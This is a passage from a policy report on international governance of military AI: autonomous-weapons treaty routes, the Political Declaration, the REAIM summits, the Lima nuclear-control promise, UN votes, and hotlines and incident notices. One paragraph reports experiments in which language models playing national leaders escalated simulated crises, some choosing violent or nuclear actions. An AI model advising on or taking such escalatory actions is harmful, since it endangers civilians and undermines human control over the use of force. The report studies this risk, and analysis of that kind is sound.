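Several campaigners concluded in November that states should negotiate somewhere else. A group of willing governments could invite others to their own conference, as Canada did for landmines, or the General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote.

The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent for the second. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus, and a few days later the General Assembly adopted it by a vote. It had 117 parties in November 2025, according to the UN's automatic transcript of a statement by South Africa's delegate to the First Committee. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia did neither. A reluctant great power can therefore later join a treaty adopted by majority vote, though this may take years and the others may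 never join.

Outside the CCW, supporters of a treaty could write the text they want. They could restore the provisions on reliability, ethics and human review that the GGE's text lost in September, cover weapons that injure without killing, and choose the two-tier structure that many of them prefer. No government could delay the talks by disputing the agenda. The treaty would bind its parties, and could also forbid them to make banned weapons, or parts for them, for anyone else. A ban on supplying parts might matter for drones, whose cameras, chips and motors come from many countries. An American or Israeli manufacturer would find it harder to sell a banned weapon if a hundred governments had promised not to buy it.

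Such a treaty would not bind states that stayed out. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out at first, and China probably would too if the ban covered more weapons than China's own narrow definition does. Some of the treaty's rules might become customary law if enough states followed them for long enough, but a government that persistently objects while a custom is forming is usually exempt from it. The armies most likely to use autonomous weapons in a major war would therefore remain free to use them.

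The membership might also be smaller than the votes in New York suggest. In 2026, 163 states supported a resolution that required nothing of them, while Stop Killer Robots counted 98 CCW parties that supported or would consider a binding instrument. Some of the 98 may decide against joining once they see the text. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Five countries that fear Russia announced in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and they are unlikely to give up another weapon that Russia can keep.

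A conference in Vienna or New York would also be no better able to check a drone's software than the one in Geneva. Supporters would have to decide whether a rule is still worth having if they can't verify it and the strongest armies reject it. Many of them would still want a ban on weapons that target people, because they expect the stigma to restrain some armies even without inspectors. That argument is much weaker for detailed limits on how long a drone may fly or how large an area it may search, since hardly anyone outside the army would know when a commander had exceeded them.

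## Can the rivals still agree on narrower limits?

Some kinds of restraint are still possible despite the rivalry. In November 2024, four months after China suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But that agreement is very narrow, and American and Chinese support for broader political commitments on military AI has shrunk since 2023.

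### The Political Declaration

The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, many of them American allies, but China and Russia had not.

A government that endorses the declaration says that its armed forces will carry out legal reviews, that senior officials will oversee the most consequential uses of AI, and that each system will have an explicit, well-defined purpose. It also promises to train personnel not to trust software too readily, to test systems throughout their service life, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are rules for managing AI well, and they do not ban any weapon or limit targets. An officer whose army followed all of them could still launch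 the drone near the village.

The February text also said that people should control every action critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The State Department dropped that sentence in November.

China's and Russia's absence from the declaration is weak evidence about whether they would accept its practices. The declaration grew out of Pentagon policy, and a rival might refuse to sign an American standard even if its own army already met it.

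The declaration's standing in Washington is now uncertain. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the American endorsement, but it has rescinded the 2024 framework that directed military users of AI to follow the declaration. Without the United States, the other endorsers could still keep their promises but would find it harder to persuade more countries to join.

### Three REAIM summits

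The REAIM summits were broader because their hosts wanted China to take part. The table shows what each text called for and how the three powers responded.

| Summit | What the text asked for | Endorsers | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | National principles for military AI and more dialogue | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Human responsibility, legal reviews, testing, and human control over nuclear use | More than 60 | Endorsed | Attended but did not endorse | Not invited |
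| Spain, February 2026 | Steps to put the earlier principles into practice | 35 of 85 participants | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The hosts left Russia out of the first two summits after its invasion of Ukraine, so it had no chance to refuse their texts. Volpi Hiebert lists Russia among the states that refused to sign in Spain, but it is unclear whether Spain invited Russia. Russia would probably have refused anyway, since it rejects the concept of responsible military AI as a Western invention.

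China sent a delegation to Seoul but refused to endorse the text, and it gave no detailed public objection. The Seoul text was more specific than the one China had accepted in The Hague, and its nuclear clause was wider than the one Xi agreed to with Biden two months later. Either difference could explain the refusal. The change of American president cannot explain it, because Biden was still in office and the United States endorsed the text.

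The American refusal in 2026 fits the change of president much better. Washington's new objection to global governance of AI would also have applied to a text meant to turn principles into practice.

Even so, two large absences can't account for a fall from more than 60 endorsers to 35. At least 25 governments that had supported the Seoul text did not support the Spanish one, and most of them are not competing for the lead in military AI. Some may have followed Washington. Others may have disliked the content, since instructions for carrying out principles are harder to endorse than the principles themselves. The Spanish text drew on a report by an expert commission advising REAIM. According to Volpi Hiebert, the commission wanted human responsibility to cover a system's whole life, from design to use, and states to bar AI from ever authorizing a nuclear strike.

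### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

The nuclear promise took about a year of contacts between the United States and China. Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. Meanwhile, American officials publicly urged China and Russia to match a promise about human control that the United States, Britain and France had already made.

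On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers the president's decision but leaves every other step in the process open to automation. A satellite first detects the heat of what may be missile launches, software classifies it, and other programs estimate where the missiles will land and how many minutes remain. Advisers then present options to the president, who decides, and a communications network carries the order to the crews.

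The false alarm of September 1983 shows why the other steps matter. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was wrong. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, so a government could replace an officer in his post with software and still keep the Lima promise. Its leader might then have to decide within minutes whether to launch, based on a false report.

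The United States already plans to use more AI around its nuclear forces. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed forces, in which AI helps analyse the incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. They also recount a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now very old, but a 2025 study of twelve newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the danger. Neither experiment involved real command systems, but both give a reason to worry about AI that only advises.

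The promise can't be checked, because no satellite can photograph who made a decision and neither side would let inspectors into its command posts.

Trump and Xi do not appear to have jointly repeated the promise. NSPM-11, the American memorandum of June 2026, omitted the country's earlier ban on automating the deployment of nuclear weapons. However, Congress had already declared in the defence authorization act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires human action. China's white paper of November 2025 calls for human control over weapons in general.

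Wider talks between the United States and China in 2025 and 2026 appear to have produced no new commitment on military AI. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China's account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects on which the two countries could cooperate. Four days later the American delegate told the First Committee that China and Russia "have not engaged in meaningful arms control", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

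### The vote on nuclear command

Mexico tried to turn promises like the one made in Lima into a general standard. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), demands that, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution is not binding, and Mexico told the First Committee that it created no new process and would cost nothing.

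The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, so China, which is not among the nine, abstained.

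The resolution takes note of the Lima promise and urges other states to make similar ones. It also quotes the French and British policy of keeping people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Three of the four governments whose promises it mentions then voted against it.

### Supporting human control and voting no

A government can do this without contradicting itself if the resolution covers more than the government promised. The United States promised in Lima that people would control the launch decision. The resolution calls for human control of the systems that surround that decision, which could include the early-warning software as well as the launch order. A government might be willing to rule out automated launch but still want AI to sort radar data without a person checking each result.

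In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate called the initiative premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment would be speculative. He also said nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. Russia also used the argument about definitions against rules on autonomous weapons, and kept opposing those rules as the definitions improved. Its objection to the forum is more plausible, because few nuclear-armed governments want the other 180 or so states to judge how they run their arsenals.

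India is the clearest example of a state that agreed but did not vote yes. Its delegate said humans would make any Indian decision to use nuclear weapons. But India also thought AI might improve command systems and objected to stigmatizing a technology, so it abstained. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on American ones for its defence, also abstained, saying the text had to balance AI's risks against its opportunities.

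Some supporters had doubts about the wording too. One paragraph warns that AI's flaws could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. In a separate vote on that paragraph, only 104 states were in favour and 47 abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. Switzerland, which supported the resolution, had abstained on the paragraph in the committee because it seemed to confuse the risks of AI with those of computers in general. Egypt's delegate instead regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back".

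ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The vote best fits the nuclear divide. France and the United Kingdom are not competing for the lead in military AI, yet they voted with the United States and Russia. The joint explanation that France delivered (2025) for itself, London and Washington on several nuclear resolutions also suggests that the American vote was not just a product of the Trump administration. If rivalry were the main cause, the nuclear powers would probably have split along its lines, but they mostly voted together against states without nuclear weapons.

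### Talks on the rest of military AI

On the same day, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI outside the nuclear field by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. China either voted in favour or did not vote. France and the United Kingdom did not join the opponents this time, so the United States is much more isolated on military AI in general than on nuclear command.

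The resolution required only a meeting, which took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) calls it the first such meeting under UN auspices and reports that the United States did not attend. Participants discussed targeting software, including the Maven system that American forces had just used against Iran. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to sharing information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia adamantly opposed anything binding. Most participants wanted more talks, and South Korea's ambassador proposed that states prepare options for the General Assembly that autumn.

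The three-day exchange of views was a chance to discuss decision support, which the talks on autonomous weapons mostly leave out, and it carried almost no risk for the participants. A government that feared only enforceable limits on its weapons would have had no reason to stay away. Washington's absence therefore fits its stated dislike of global AI governance better than a fear of losing ground to China.

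It is unclear what the General Assembly did with either subject in the autumn of 2026. The 2025 resolution had put nuclear command on its agenda again, but no result of a new vote has been widely reported. In November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian-sponsored resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. According to Kommersant, the resolution calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life but leaves out military uses. Russia is evidently willing to write international principles for AI if they don't cover its armed forces.

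### Why nuclear command is easier

The promise Washington and Beijing made in Lima on nuclear command is about as hard to verify as a limit on a drone's software. So neither the difficulty of verification nor their rivalry can explain by itself why they made that promise and not one about drones.

Whether rivals agree to a limit depends more on how useful the capability is to them. The United States and China gave up automated nuclear launch, which neither wanted, much as armies gave up blinding lasers. A country would gain very little by handing the launch decision to a machine, especially if some of its missiles are on submarines that would survive a first strike and could retaliate hours later. Leaders also have strong personal reasons to keep the decision. Autonomy in a drone, by contrast, is a real advantage because the drone can keep operating when its signal is jammed.

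The rivals also share this danger to an unusual degree. The United States loses nothing, and may even gain, if a Chinese drone attacks the wrong truck. But if Chinese software started a nuclear war by mistake, American cities could be among the first targets, so the United States benefits from China's caution almost as much as from its own. This is close to the race models' assumption that a disaster hits everyone.

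The rule is also simple, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A promise that a person will decide whether to use them needs no list of permitted targets and no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Support from the nuclear powers disappeared once the promise extended to warning and communications, where AI is more useful and the line between helping a person and replacing one is harder to draw.

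This advantage may not extend to every nuclear power. A country that fears that a first strike could kill its leaders has more reason to automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. The UN resolution mentions promises from China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom, but none from Russia.

The Lima promise is also weak evidence that the rivals could agree to something that required them to give something up. People who blame rivalry for the missing rules can reply that Washington and Beijing agreed only because the promise changed nothing. A promise to keep trained officers checking early-warning alerts would be a much better test. Each country would have to spend money and perhaps lose a minute or two of warning time, but would still benefit if the other kept the promise.

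### Hotlines, notices and shared terms

Fujimoto and Benz distinguish confidence-building measures from arms control because they reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. They think it may be too early for treaties on military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to a 2020 proposal by Horowitz and colleagues for the leading AI countries to begin with confidence-building measures. Since inspectors can't reliably verify military software, measures that work without inspection are more useful for military AI than they were for missiles.

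Suppose an uncrewed Chinese patrol boat turns towards an American destroyer near Taiwan and doesn't answer the radio. The captain can't tell whether it is attacking, testing the destroyer's reactions or malfunctioning, and has perhaps two minutes to decide whether to sink it. If the two commands had a hotline, a Chinese officer could say that the boat has a software fault and carries no explosives, and that its crew on shore is trying to stop it. The captain doesn't have to believe this, but if the boat slows down when the officer said it would, the captain has some evidence that the explanation is true and a reason to wait.

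An incident notice would help after an accident. Each navy could promise to report, within a day, any case in which one of its uncrewed vessels moved dangerously or fired without an order, giving the time, the place and the type of vessel. The report wouldn't have to explain the fault, which an enemy might exploit. A government could abuse the system by sending a boat deliberately and calling it a malfunction, although the excuse would become less believable each time it was used. Notices would therefore be nearly useless against a state that wants a confrontation.

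Shared testing terms would be less dramatic but might be more useful in the long run. Russia reasonably complains that nobody has defined words like "reliable". The three governments could agree to call a navigation system 99% reliable only if testers are 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Showing this would take about 300 trials in a row without a failure. They could also agree that any claim of reliability must state whether the trials took place under jamming, in fog or near civilian ships. No government would have to share code or test results, but each would know what the others meant. Its engineers could also use the same terms when they argued with commanders who were impatient to deploy a system.

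These measures could prevent some accidents from turning into battles, though they would not show which software a drone runs or stop an army from using autonomous weapons. They would require much less of the three governments than a treaty would, and parts of them already exist. The United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline and an agreement on incidents at sea, and in 2014 the American and Chinese militaries agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships and aircraft. The two militaries could add uncrewed vessels to those rules without waiting for the talks in Geneva.

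The harder problem is getting both sides to use the measures in a crisis. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defense secretary asked to speak to China's defense minister over an existing line, but China declined.
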